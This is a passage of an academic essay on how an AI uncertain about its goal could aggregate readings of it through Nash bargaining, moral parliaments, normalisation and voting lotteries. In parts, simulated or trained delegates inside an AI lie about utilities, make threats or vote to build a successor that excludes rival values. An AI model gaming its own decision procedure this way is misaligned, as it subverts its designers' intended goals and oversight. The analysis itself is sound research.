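A disagreement point like this could arise if doing nothing is a disaster on the probable reading. For example, the AI might be running a hospital's ventilators, and on its improbable reading almost nothing might matter except electricity bills. If doing nothing were the disagreement point, the probable reading would have a weaker bargaining position because action is urgent on that reading. The agent would get the same result if it set the disagreement point at each reading's lowest value over all its options, and one hopeless option were worth (−2000, −1). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, partly because it is unclear how to choose the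 disagreement point.

With the lowest frontier values, (0, 0), the agent has only a 1% chance of doing B. The random-dictator point gives the same result in this case. It also guarantees that, however many options there are, the bargain is worth at least as much on reading 1 as a 99% chance of the best option on reading 1 and a 1% chance of the best option on reading 2. This limits how much value can be lost to an improbable reading, so the random-dictator point is the best of these candidates for an agent trying to avoid both paralysis and extreme readings.

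The guarantee is weaker when the best option on reading 2 is a catastrophe on reading 1. If A and B are the only options, the agent does B 1% of the time, however terrible B is on reading 1. If the parties could choose their own fallback strategies, they could also use them as threats. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes these strategies as jointly defining the disagreement point.

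### Normalisation and fixed numbers of delegates

Normalisation also limits the influence of extreme readings, because dividing a reading's utilities by their spread cancels the overall size of its stakes. If Heiyau has only two options, helping insects or helping people, range normalisation makes the gap between them equal to 1 on each view. She then helps people, because she has more credence in the view that favours doing so.

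However, the hopeless option that spoils the bargain also spoils this method. With A, B and an option worth (−2000, −1), the ranges are 2010 and 11. A's advantage on reading 1 contributes 0.99 × 10/2010, or about 0.0049, and B's advantage on reading 2 contributes 0.01 × 10/11, or about 0.0091, so the agent does B. This method switches from A to B when the hopeless option's value on reading 1 falls below −1079, almost exactly where Nash's rule stops choosing A at all. The main difference is that Nash's rule moves from A to B gradually.

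A parliament limits extreme readings by fixing the number of delegates. Newberry and Ord point out that a theory can't gain influence overall by treating more decisions as important. This limit doesn't depend on a disagreement point that someone could set at −2000.

The drawback is that the parliament's choices can form a cycle. Newberry and Ord give an example with three equally probable theories and three options, labelled X, Y and Z here to distinguish them from the happiness AI's options.

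| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Newberry and Ord call this kind of intransitivity "almost a necessary price" for avoiding domination by extreme theories, and cite a result from the philosopher Nick Beckstead.

### Beckstead's trilemma

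*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) introduces that result with a story. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had a probability below 10⁻²¹ of working.

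Any way of valuing such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive properties:

- **Timidity:** it sometimes refuses a tiny reduction in the probability of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes.
- **Recklessness:** it gives up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently enormous prize.
- **Non-transitivity:** it sometimes ranks one gamble above a second and the second above a third, but doesn't rank the first above the third.

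If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability. We can therefore lower the probability slightly and raise the prize enough that each new gamble is better than the last. A finite number of these steps can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If the ranking is transitive, the last gamble must be better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless.

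Beckstead and Thomas extend the argument to uncertainty between theories. Suppose every theory ranks gambles by expected utility, the agent does so too, and the agent respects Pareto improvements. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with positive weights. If one theory is reckless, its utilities have no upper limit, even when multiplied by a small weight. Assuming, as Beckstead and Thomas do, that the other theories don't count the prize as bad enough to cancel this out, the sum has no upper limit either and the agent is reckless. This holds for any positive weight, so neither a low credence nor a fixed normalisation can prevent the agent's recklessness.

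Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on weak assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. They imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and can spend its resources either on building a utopia or on looking for an infinite payoff. If reckless, it would probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue until it was completely certain of failure, which it might never be.

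Normalising afresh for each decision prevents one reading from dominating in this way, but it can produce cycles of choices, as the parliament can. Nash's rule with a fixed disagreement point ranks all eligible options by one formula, so it avoids cycles and must therefore be timid or reckless. With credences of 0.99 and 0.01, an option that halves the gain on reading 1 wins only if it multiplies the gain on reading 2 by more than 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. An ordinary sum would require a far smaller increase. But if reading 2's utilities have no upper limit, some possible option could provide a gain that large, and a large enough prize could make up for almost any reduction in its probability. The rule is therefore reckless, although it never lets reading 1 fall below its disagreement value. That protection is almost worthless when the disagreement value is −2000, but valuable when it is close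 to what reading 1 could otherwise have had.

An agent can avoid both recklessness and cycles by capping each reading's utilities, which makes the agent timid. Newberry and Ord suggest that timid approaches to moral uncertainty may be worth exploring. A cap may be easier to justify for a goal than for a moral theory, since designers can sometimes say how much of something would be enough. But Beckstead and Thomas warn that timidity can make an agent's choices depend on distant events it cannot influence. For example, if the happiness AI's cap applied to all the smiles in the world, news that people on another continent were already smiling a great deal could leave it with almost no reason to help the people in front of it.

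## Lies, broken deals and threats between readings

Bargaining and voting schemes can limit the influence of extreme readings only if the utilities they use are accurate and the parties keep their agreements. People who bargain often exaggerate, break promises and make threats. A utility function can do none of this, because it is only a list of numbers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical". If the happiness AI stores both readings' utilities and applies Nash's rule itself, there is nobody who can lie or break a deal.

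Tactics such as lies and threats become possible when a person or an agent with its own aims represents a reading. An AI could simulate delegates by asking what a clever advocate of each reading would do. Its developers could also train a separate agent for each reading to maximise that reading's utility, then let the agents vote. Training would then reward tactical voting whenever it increases that utility. If two departments each wrote one of the readings, both also have a reason to exaggerate when the AI asks how much the options matter.

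### An agreement nobody has to keep

Under proportional chances voting, delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Both groups then do better by agreeing on C than by making no deal, but each delegate still has to fill in her ballot. The table gives the expected utility for reading 1, then reading 2, depending on whether each group keeps the agreement or votes for its favourite.

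| | Reading 2's delegates vote for C | Reading 2's delegates vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1's delegates vote for C | 8, 6 | 4.8, 7.6 |
| Reading 1's delegates vote for A | 9.2, 2.4 | 6, 4 |

If only reading 1's delegates break the agreement, for example, A has a 60% chance and C a 40% chance, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 on reading 1. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each group does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other group does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it. A single delegate also gains by breaking the agreement. If one of reading 1's delegates switches from C to A, she moves 1% of the probability to an option that is better by 2, a gain of 0.02. One of reading 2's delegates gains 0.04 by switching from C to B.

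Delegates who can't make binding deals will therefore cast 60 votes for A and 40 for B. In Bostrom's scheme the option with the most votes wins, so the AI does A, as it would under the favourite-reading rule. Newberry and Ord let delegates make deals but do not say what would make delegates keep them.

*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* is a forum thread in which volunteers tried to turn Bostrom's sketch into a formal model. One commenter suggests letting delegates sell their votes outright, since a seller can't change her mind about a vote she no longer holds. This works for trades across issues, where a delegate who received a favour in Monday's vote would otherwise have no reason to return it on Tuesday. But selling votes can't produce the compromise, C, in a single vote among A, B, C and N. Whoever holds a ballot will mark it for her own favourite,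 so swapping ballots changes nothing. A compromise on a single issue needs a contract about how to fill in the ballot, and someone to enforce it.

### Misreporting what matters

Adding up the readings' utilities requires no promises, but it relies on reports, which delegates can falsify. With honest reports, the AI chooses C under variance normalisation, which is worth 6 on reading 2. Suppose reading 2's delegates instead claim that only N matters, and report 1 for N and 0 for everything else. The standard deviation of this report is 0.433, so N counts for 1/0.433, or about 2.31, before weighting by credence. The totals become 1.72 for N, 1.59 for A, 1.27 for C and 0 for B. The AI therefore chooses N and does nothing, which raises the value on reading 2 from 6 to 8.

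A greedier lie would have failed. If reading 2's delegates had claimed that only B matters, B would have scored 0.92 and A would have won, which is the worst result for them. They need to know roughly what the other utilities are to lie successfully.

Reading 1's delegates have an even better lie. If they claim that only A matters, A starts with a lead of 0.6 × 2.31 = 1.39 over every other option. Under variance normalisation, two of four options can differ by at most 2.83 standard deviations, so reading 2's delegates can overcome a lead of at most 0.4 × 2.83 = 1.13. A therefore wins whatever reading 2's delegates report, and when both sides lie as well as they can, the AI again follows the reading with the most weight.

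Range normalisation fails in the same way. Heitzig and Simmons explain in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that tactical voters who score options from 0 to 100 almost never have a reason to use the scores in between. A commenter in the forum thread expects the same of delegates who trade votes, because an offer to move from 0 to 1 on an issue should get more in return than an offer to move from 0.45 to 1. Every delegate will then claim to be at an extreme, and the reports will contain no information about who cares most.

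The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows how general the problem is. Suppose a rule picks a winner from voters' rankings without using chance, at least three options can win, and voters may have any preferences. Then either one voter always gets her way, which makes the rule a dictatorship, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences. Gibbard's version also covers rules that collect scores instead of rankings. The favourite-reading rule is safe from lies because it is a dictatorship, so no other reading's report affects the result.

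The theorem does not apply if the possible preferences are suitably restricted, as they are for the click-and-smile goal. The options can be placed on a line in the order A, C, N, B, from most clicks to most smiles. Every reading of the form αc + (1 − α)s has a favourite on this line and ranks options lower the further they are from it in either direction. The agent can ask each delegate for her favourite and choose the median, weighted by credence. A delegate can then change the result only by claiming a favourite on the far side of the median from her real one, which moves the result away from what she wants. If credence is spread evenly over α, the median reading has α = 0.5 and the agent chooses C. If there are only two readings, with credences 0.6 and 0.4, the median is A.

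Armstrong claims in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no normalisation method that respects Pareto improvements is immune to lying unless it makes one reading a dictator. He adds that variance normalisation resists lying, in a certain sense, if the liar doesn't know what the other utility functions will be. He credits this result to Cotton-Barratt and says he did not fully understand it.

The voting-power argument in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* suggests why it might be true. Suppose a delegate's reading has a small credence and she has no idea which options are close to winning. The chance that her report reverses the order of two options is proportional to the gap she reports between them, and what she gains from the reversal is the true gap. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to

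Σⱼ Σₖ (v(oⱼ) − v(oₖ))·(u(oⱼ) − u(oₖ)),

where v is her report and u is the truth. This sum is proportional to the covariance of v and u. Since variance normalisation fixes the spread of v, she can only affect the correlation, which is highest when she tells the truth. The claim that only N matters has a correlation of 0.31 with reading 2's real utilities, so a delegate this ignorant would get only 31% of the benefit of honesty. Under range normalisation she should lie even if she knows nothing about the others, by giving the top score to every option above her average and the bottom score to every option below it.

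### Lying to Nash's rule

Under Nash's rule, exaggerating all of one's reported utilities by the same factor doesn't change the outcome, but misreporting the shape of one's utility can. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two people who divide a single good and can misreport how quickly their utility levels off as their share grows. Whatever the other person reports, each does best to claim that their own utility doesn't level off at all, and the result is an equal split.

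For example, suppose a woman and a man are dividing a good. Her utility is the square root of her share, x, and his utility is his share, 1 − x. If both are honest and each gets nothing without a deal, Nash's rule maximises √x·(1 − x), which gives her a third of the good. If she claims that her utility also equals her share, she gets half.

That is a fairly harmless lie, but delegates have more to lie about when their readings differ over several options. With the lowest frontier values, (0, 0), as the disagreement point, Nash's rule chooses the compromise, C. If reading 2's delegates report that C is worth 3.3 to them instead of 6, and are otherwise honest, the rule chooses N with probability 0.65 and C with probability 0.35. That lottery is really worth about 7.3 on reading 2, more than the 6 they would get by reporting honestly.

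A lie can also shift the disagreement point. The random-dictator point protects poorly against lies because it depends on each reading's favourite option, which gives delegates a reason to claim a favourite that scores very badly on the other readings. Suppose the AI also has option D, worth −90 on reading 1 and 0 on reading 2, and reading 2's delegates claim that it is worth 10.1 on theirs. D then looks like their favourite, so the random-dictator point falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−90) = −30 on reading 1. On reading 2 it is 4.04, using the delegates' false value for D. Nash's rule now selects B for certain, which is what reading 2's delegates wanted.

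### Nash's theory of threats

The claim about D works like a threat, since it makes failure to agree look terrible for reading 1. Nash added real threats to his theory in 1953. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model as a two-stage game. Each player first independently chooses a threat, which she will carry out if they don't agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the players then receive the Nash bargaining solution for that point. Since the solution is always on the Pareto frontier, when one player gains from a better threat, the other loses. Nash showed that the game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs.

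A good threat would hurt the other side much more than the side making it. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and reading 2's delegates commit themselves to sabotage worth (−20, −1) if they don't get an acceptable deal. Before the threat, moving from C to N cuts reading 1's gain from 8 to 5 (38%) and raises reading 2's from 6 to 8 (33%). After the threat, the same move cuts reading 1's gain from 28 to 25 (11%) and raises reading 2's from 7 to 9 (29%). Nash's rule therefore switches from C to N, and the AI does nothing, even though nobody carries out the sabotage.

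Reading 1's delegates could answer with a threat worth (−1, −20). If the two kinds of damage add together, the disagreement point becomes (−21, −21) and Nash's rule selects C again, but any failure to agree would now be a disaster on both readings.

Once a bargainer has failed to get a deal, she usually has no reason to carry out a threat that also hurts her, so the model needs some way to enforce threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, note that this is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Their 2007 paper shows how reputation can replace enforcement. Suppose there is a small chance that a player is a stubborn type, who demands a fixed share and behaves aggressively until she gets it. A rational player can then guarantee herself almost all of the share Nash's theory predicts by imitating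 a type that demands that share and carries out Nash's threat in the meantime. Delegates who meet often might therefore be able to make credible threats even if the agent gives them no formal way to commit.

### Blackmail and clever delegates

In a comment reproduced in the forum thread, Bostrom says that the imaginary delegates should not engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord have not fully specified what this rules out. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in the same thread that delegates should not negotiate quite as real agents do. For example, none should threaten to adopt an extremely harmful policy to gain leverage. He also asks whether some form of negotiation matches the right answer exactly, or whether negotiation is only an awkward way to approximate it.

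A reply to Yudkowsky treats threats as one example of the wider problem that intelligent delegates will think of things nobody planned for. A superintelligent AI's delegates might be very inventive, and there is no reason to expect their inventions to bring the parliament closer to the right answer. The reply suggests giving delegates a fixed procedure for accepting or refusing deals, or replacing the parliament with an algorithm merely inspired by one. This seems right. A parliament helps people think about moral uncertainty because they can guess how reasonable delegates would behave, and those guesses are much less useful when the delegates are cleverer than the person guessing.

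Another commenter describes a problem discussed at two workshops in Boston. Suppose an AI that decides by a vote among several value systems is about to build a more powerful successor, and one proposal would have it represent only some of them. Delegates for the included value systems will vote for the proposal, and the rest will vote against it. In the happiness AI's parliament, reading 1's 60 delegates could win a vote for a successor in which reading 2 has no seats. The workshop participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this. A special rule for building successors might, but it would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes.

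One response is for delegates to agree, before they know which such proposals will come up, never to support them. But a delegate who expects a chance to lock out her opponents before they can lock her out may refuse to sign.

### Ignorance and honesty by design

Newberry and Ord rely on the delegates not knowing that the most popular option always wins. They grant that delegates in a real parliament would eventually notice this, but point out that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. In a footnote, they suggest setting aside the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in the same way. This is reasonable in a thought experiment, but an AI that runs simulated delegates would have to keep them ignorant in practice, even though they may be as clever as the AI and know most of what it knows.

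Keeping delegates ignorant also has drawbacks even when it works. The delegates expect to gain by breaking the agreement on C because they believe in the lottery. Hiding the readings' utilities would make lying unprofitable under variance normalisation, at least roughly, but delegates who don't know what the others want will struggle to find a compromise. A commenter in the forum thread proposes adding dummy bills, so that delegates have something to trade when there is only one real decision, but admits that this is ugly. Reading 2's delegates might then make a poor trade, giving way on the real decision in return for winning a fake one.

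A more direct remedy is to stop relying on delegates' reports. In response to the argument about exaggeration, another commenter proposes a decree that makes all delegates' true utility functions visible, and sees no disadvantage in it. An agent that already holds the utility functions can do this easily, and it removes lying altogether. The agent can then also calculate what honest and reliable delegates would agree to, so it no longer needs delegates.

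The drawback is that the parliament can no longer settle anything the formula leaves open. Somebody still has to choose the rule and the disagreement point. One participant in the thread observes that writing down the right score to maximise would amount to solving the whole problem. Computing preferences also doesn't help if the utilities came from people with an interest in the result. But I see little objection to it for an agent that worked out its own readings, because simulating advocates who might lie about numbers the agent already has seems pointless.

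### Promises and threats are hard to separate

The agreement on C holds if delegates can make binding commitments. Nash assumed they could, and an agent that counts the ballots itself can enforce such commitments by rejecting any ballot that breaks a deal. But a delegate who can bind herself to vote for C may also be able to bind herself to sabotage, or to a successor without reading 2.

The agent could enforce a commitment only if the result is no worse, on any reading, than what would happen without commitments. The agreement on C passes this test, because (8, 6) is better than (6, 4) on both readings. The sabotage fails on reading 1 and the lock-out fails on reading 2. The drawback is that an objection on any single reading is enough to block a new commitment. When no agreement suits all the delegates, they vote for their favourites and the AI does A.

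A ban on threats needs some way to recognise them. If B were worth −20 on reading 1, reading 2's delegates could do great damage just by voting for B, the option they like best. A reasonable test is whether they would act the same way if doing so could not influence anyone. Voting for B passes because B is best on reading 2, but the sabotage fails because it is worth −1 to the delegates who threaten it. An agent can build this test into Nash's rule by using the random-dictator point, where each reading's delegates only do what is best for them.

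Even so, a reading gains when its favourite option is terrible for the other readings. If B is worth −20 on reading 1, the random-dictator point is (−2, 4), and Nash's rule gives N probability 0.73 and C probability 0.27, whereas with the original B it gave C probability 1. The false claim about D works through the same effect, so banning threats achieves little unless the agent also knows the true utilities.

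### Lotteries that reward consensus

Heitzig and Simmons assume that voters are tactical and look for voting methods that still find compromises. In their test case, three factions each have a favourite that the other two dislike. Two of the factions like one compromise nearly as much as their favourites, and all three like another compromise nearly as much. If one faction has a majority and votes tactically, ordinary methods choose its favourite. Heitzig and Simmons want the compromise that suits everyone to always win. If only the two-faction compromise is available, they want it to win with a probability equal to those factions' combined share of the voters, and the third faction's favourite to win otherwise. This requires a voting method that involves chance.

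Their *Nash Lottery* asks each voter to rate every option from 0 to 100, and then picks the probabilities that maximise

Σᵢ log(Σₓ rᵢₓ·pₓ),

where rᵢₓ is voter i's rating of option x and pₓ is that option's chance of winning. This is Nash's rule with a disagreement value of 0 for every voter, so the happiness AI would choose C if its delegates were honest. Heitzig and Simmons prove that the logarithm is the only function that gives every group power in proportion to its size. They also show that a full consensus wins in a certain tactical equilibrium of their test case. But reading 2's delegates could still gain by understating the value of C, as they could under Nash's rule.

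Oddly, a voter who raises her rating of one option can also make a different option more likely to win. Suppose one voter rates three options 6, 0 and 2, and another rates them 0, 12 and 9. The second option has no chance of winning. If the first voter raises her rating of the first option from 6 to 12, the second option's chance rises to 50%, although she still rates it 0.

Heitzig and Simmons prefer their other method, *Maximal Partial Consensus* (MaxParC), which builds conditional promises into the ballot. A voter who rates an option r approves it provided fewer than r per cent of all voters fail to approve it. She always approves an option she rates 100, such as her favourite, and never approves one she rates 0. After working out who approves what, the method draws one ballot at random. Among the options approved by the voter who cast it, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

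Suppose all 100 of the happiness AI's delegates give their favourite a rating of 100 and C a rating of 1. They all approve C, so everyone's condition holds and C wins whichever ballot the AI draws. If reading 1's delegates lower their rating of C to 0, 60% of the delegates no longer approve it, so the condition set by reading 2's delegates fails and every delegate's vote goes back to their own favourite.

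| | Reading 2's delegates rate C at 1 | Reading 2's delegates rate C at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1's delegates rate C at 1 | 8, 6 | 6, 4 |
| Reading 1's delegates rate C at 0 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |

The prisoner's dilemma has disappeared, because neither group can gain by withdrawing, and rating C at 1 is never worse than rating it at 0. A single delegate can't take advantage of the others either, because even one refusal in a hundred prevents a rating of 1. The counting procedure enforces the agreement, so the delegates don't have to trust each other.

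MaxParC does not prevent threats. If option D is available, reading 2's delegates could threaten to rate it 100 and everything else 0 unless the others accept N. Reading 1's delegates would then face a 40% chance of −90 and might well give in.

Heitzig and Simmons tested the two methods in simulations of more than 2.5 million group decisions, reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020). They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for her least-preferred option to 100% for her favourite. Average satisfaction was about 67% under four common majority methods, 61% under both of their own, and 57% under drawing one ballot at random. A majority of the simulated voters usually preferred the results of the majority methods. Tactical voters gained no clear advantage over lazy ones, but the simulated tactics were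 presumably much cruder than those a capable AI could devise.

The methods also have to pick an option by a real lottery when there is no consensus. The most likely option had an average probability of about 65% under MaxParC and 53% under the Nash Lottery. Replacing the draw with a secret count of votes would bring back Bostrom's scheme and its need to keep delegates ignorant. Heitzig and Simmons think such lotteries suit frequent, everyday decisions better than rare ones with high stakes, because the luck evens out over time. That evening out helps little when a single draw could do permanent harm.

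## Sequences of decisions, and what trained agents did

An agent that will make many decisions has more room for compromise than an agent that makes only one. If reading 1 has a lot at stake today and reading 2 has a lot at stake tomorrow, the agent can follow reading 1 today and reading 2 tomorrow. Under most of the schemes, the agent finds such a plan only if it settles both decisions together.

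### Two choices, apart or together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to support homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. According to total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. According to common-sense morality, letting two die is much better than killing one, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk. The table gives the value of each combination of choices under total utilitarianism, then under common-sense morality.

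| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Suppose Jenny applies Nash's rule to each choice separately, with the lowest available values as the disagreement point. Each choice has two options, one better on each theory, so under the rule she tosses a fair coin both times. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. She has a one in four chance of killing someone and helping the homeless, which is worth −9 on both. If she treats the two choices as one choice among four combinations, under Nash's rule she chooses to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both.

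Two separate bargains miss this compromise because Nash's rule ignores the scale of each theory's utilities. The rule can't reflect, within a single choice between two options, that the first theory has 19 times as much at stake in the donation as in the killing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a usable rule should give much the same answer however the agent divides up its decisions, a condition they call "small-world consistency". The most complete description of Jenny's situation would cover every choice she will ever make, and nobody can calculate with that.

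They say that adding the theories' scores avoids the problem, as long as the theories treat the two choices as separable. This is true if the unit stays the same. In the table's units, the two charities differ by 19 on the first theory and by 1 on the second, so Jenny reduces extinction risk whether or not she considers the two choices together. But if she normalises afresh for each choice, the gap between the options becomes equal on both theories, and both choices are ties. With a credence of 0.51 in the first theory, she would then kill the one person and reduce extinction risk, a combination worth −10 on the second theory. If she normalised once over all four combinations, she would still choose the compromise.

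### Voting too often, or only once

A parliament that votes on each decision separately can miss compromises and, worse, can make a series of trades that leaves it with less than it started with. Newberry and Ord describe a voting cycle in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. An agent that starts with X is open to a value pump, in which it swaps X for Z, Z for Y, and Y for a slightly damaged version of X.

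Newberry and Ord also warn that separate votes can produce a *dominated sequence*, a series of decisions that is worse on every theory than some other series available to the agent. This can happen without a cycle. Suppose three equally probable readings have equal numbers of delegates, who vote on three proposals. Each proposal is worth 1 on two of the readings and −3 on the third, and a different reading loses each time. Two-thirds of the delegates support each proposal, so all three pass. The total is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 on every reading, whereas rejecting all three would have been worth 0.

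The delegates can avoid this by deciding on all three proposals at once. Without a deal, each group would vote to pass the two proposals it likes. Passing those two is worth 2 on the group's own reading and −2 on each of the others. Under proportional chances voting, each group then expects −2/3, so all of them gain by agreeing to reject everything.

However, bundling quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty yes-or-no decisions already have more than a million combinations, and Newberry and Ord concede that a single vote on everything the agent will ever do would offer little or no practical guidance. They recommend that a person use common sense and convene the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly clear options. That is reasonable advice for a person, but an agent that acts thousands of times a day needs a rule for what to bundle, and the choice of rule favours some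 theories over others. If 51 of Jenny's 100 delegates represent the first theory, they can win both of her choices in separate votes, which is worth 10 to them, while the compromise is worth 9. If they knew that the majority always wins, they would vote against bundling.

Lotteries also become more dangerous with repetition. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) imagine an agent that could permanently shut down the internet, which is desirable only under a theory with a credence of 0.1%. If the agent randomly draws a theory to follow at every step, it has a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps. Drawing once for a whole plan would keep the chance at 0.1%. But many teams may deploy such agents, each with its own draw, and any change in credences could require a new draw.

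### When credences change after a deal

Delegates who concede one decision in exchange for a later one depend on the later decision going as agreed. Suppose Jenny's delegates agree on the compromise, and she begins by letting two people die. She then reads an argument that raises her credence in common-sense morality to 0.9. If she bargains afresh over the donation, Nash's rule gives the homeless charity a 90% chance. The first theory's delegates conceded on the killing, but they now have only a 10% chance of getting the donation they wanted in return.

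Suppose these delegates had known that Jenny was about to read something that would raise her credence in one theory or the other to 0.9. If the first theory is correct, what she reads favours it with probability 0.9, so the money goes to extinction risk with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The deal is then worth 0.82 × 9 − 0.18 × 10 = 5.58 to them instead of 9.

Jenny could make the deal binding, but then she might have to keep a promise to a theory she has come to reject. A person who made a concession would still be owed something in return after losing an argument, but a theory would not. Likewise, if the happiness AI's designers explain that they meant smiles, the AI has no reason to keep producing clicks to make up for an earlier concession.

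Adding the theories' values in a fixed unit handles this more easily. After Jenny's credence changes, she compares 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 in favour of reducing extinction risk with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in favour of helping the homeless, so she carries out the original plan without having promised anything. She would abandon it only if her credence in the first theory fell below 5%. This is an advantage for an agent that expects to learn more about its goal, provided it has a unit it can trust.

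### Weights that settle a bet

A good policy for two parties should sometimes change how much weight it gives each of them over time. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) consider Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Both prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from halving the cake.

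The general result, which Critch (2017) had derived in an earlier form in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, covers any two owners with different beliefs. Let w₁ and w₂ be their starting weights. Let Pⱼ be the probability that owner j's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions, and let Eⱼ[Uⱼ] be the utility that owner j now expects. A policy is Pareto optimal, by the owners' own estimates at the start, if and only if for some starting weights it always chooses the action that maximises

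w₁·P₁·E₁[U₁] + w₂·P₂·E₂[U₂].

The owner whose beliefs better predicted the observations therefore gains weight over time. If both owners have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the weights stay in the same proportion and the rule becomes the fixed weighted sum of Harsanyi's theorem.

Desai and colleagues tried this in FrozenLake, a simulated grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal. The first owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice would make a fifth of its moves go wrong. When every move worked, the agent headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Eight successes in a row had a probability of 1 under the first owner's beliefs and 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, under the second's. When the ice was slippery, the first move went wrong. The first owner had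 thought this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

They also ran 100 simulations from each position, under the losing owner's beliefs, to estimate what that owner would expect at each stage. In the first case, the second owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. An owner in that situation may be tempted to end the partnership.

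This shift need not arise among readings of one goal, because they usually share a world model. The agent then assigns the same probabilities to what its camera will show under each reading, so what it sees doesn't favour any of them. A shared world model also leaves no difference in beliefs to bet on. If Alice and Bob both thought red and green equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each of them, which is less than the value of half a cake.

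Evidence about the goal itself, by contrast, should change the readings' weights. If reading 1 is correct, old design notes are more likely to discuss clicks, so finding such notes should raise its weight. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which a reading's new credence is proportional to its old credence multiplied by the probability it gives to the evidence. The agent only has to update its credences and keep adding. The case closest to Alice and Bob is an agent undecided between two world models, with a different reading tied to each. Evidence for one model would then also raise the weight of the reading tied to it.

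### Voting budgets and trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents to act under moral uncertainty using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Each moral theory i has its own reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total reward under theory i if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows the policy that the theories jointly produce.

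Their first method is *Nash voting*. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and the method is unrelated to Nash bargaining. A separate neural network represents each theory and receives the same voting budget for a whole episode. At each step, network i casts a vote vᵢ(a), positive or negative, on every action a. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

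Σ pᵢ·vᵢ(a),

where pᵢ is the theory's credence. Each network then pays Σₐ |vᵢ(a)| from its budget. If it tries to spend more than it has left, the program scales its votes down to fit.

Credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets, so that a theory doesn't gain influence by splitting. Suppose credences set the budgets instead, and a vote of strength v uses a fraction v² of the total budget. A theory with 40% of the budget could cast a vote of √0.4, or about 0.63, and would lose to a rival with 60%, whose vote would be about 0.77. If the first theory split into two identical theories with 20% each, their votes would add up to 2√0.2, or about 0.89, and they would win.

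*Variance voting* removes the networks' freedom to choose their votes. If there are k actions and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over them, the method first calculates

σᵢ² = the average over situations s of (1/k)·Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))².

The agent then takes the action that maximises

Σ pᵢ·(Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))/√(σᵢ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is variance normalisation with one scale for all the situations that the agent meets under its policy. Ecoffet and Lehman show that Nash voting with squared costs leads to the same formula if each network has to report its true preferences and may choose only their zero and unit, assuming that the sequence of situations is fixed.

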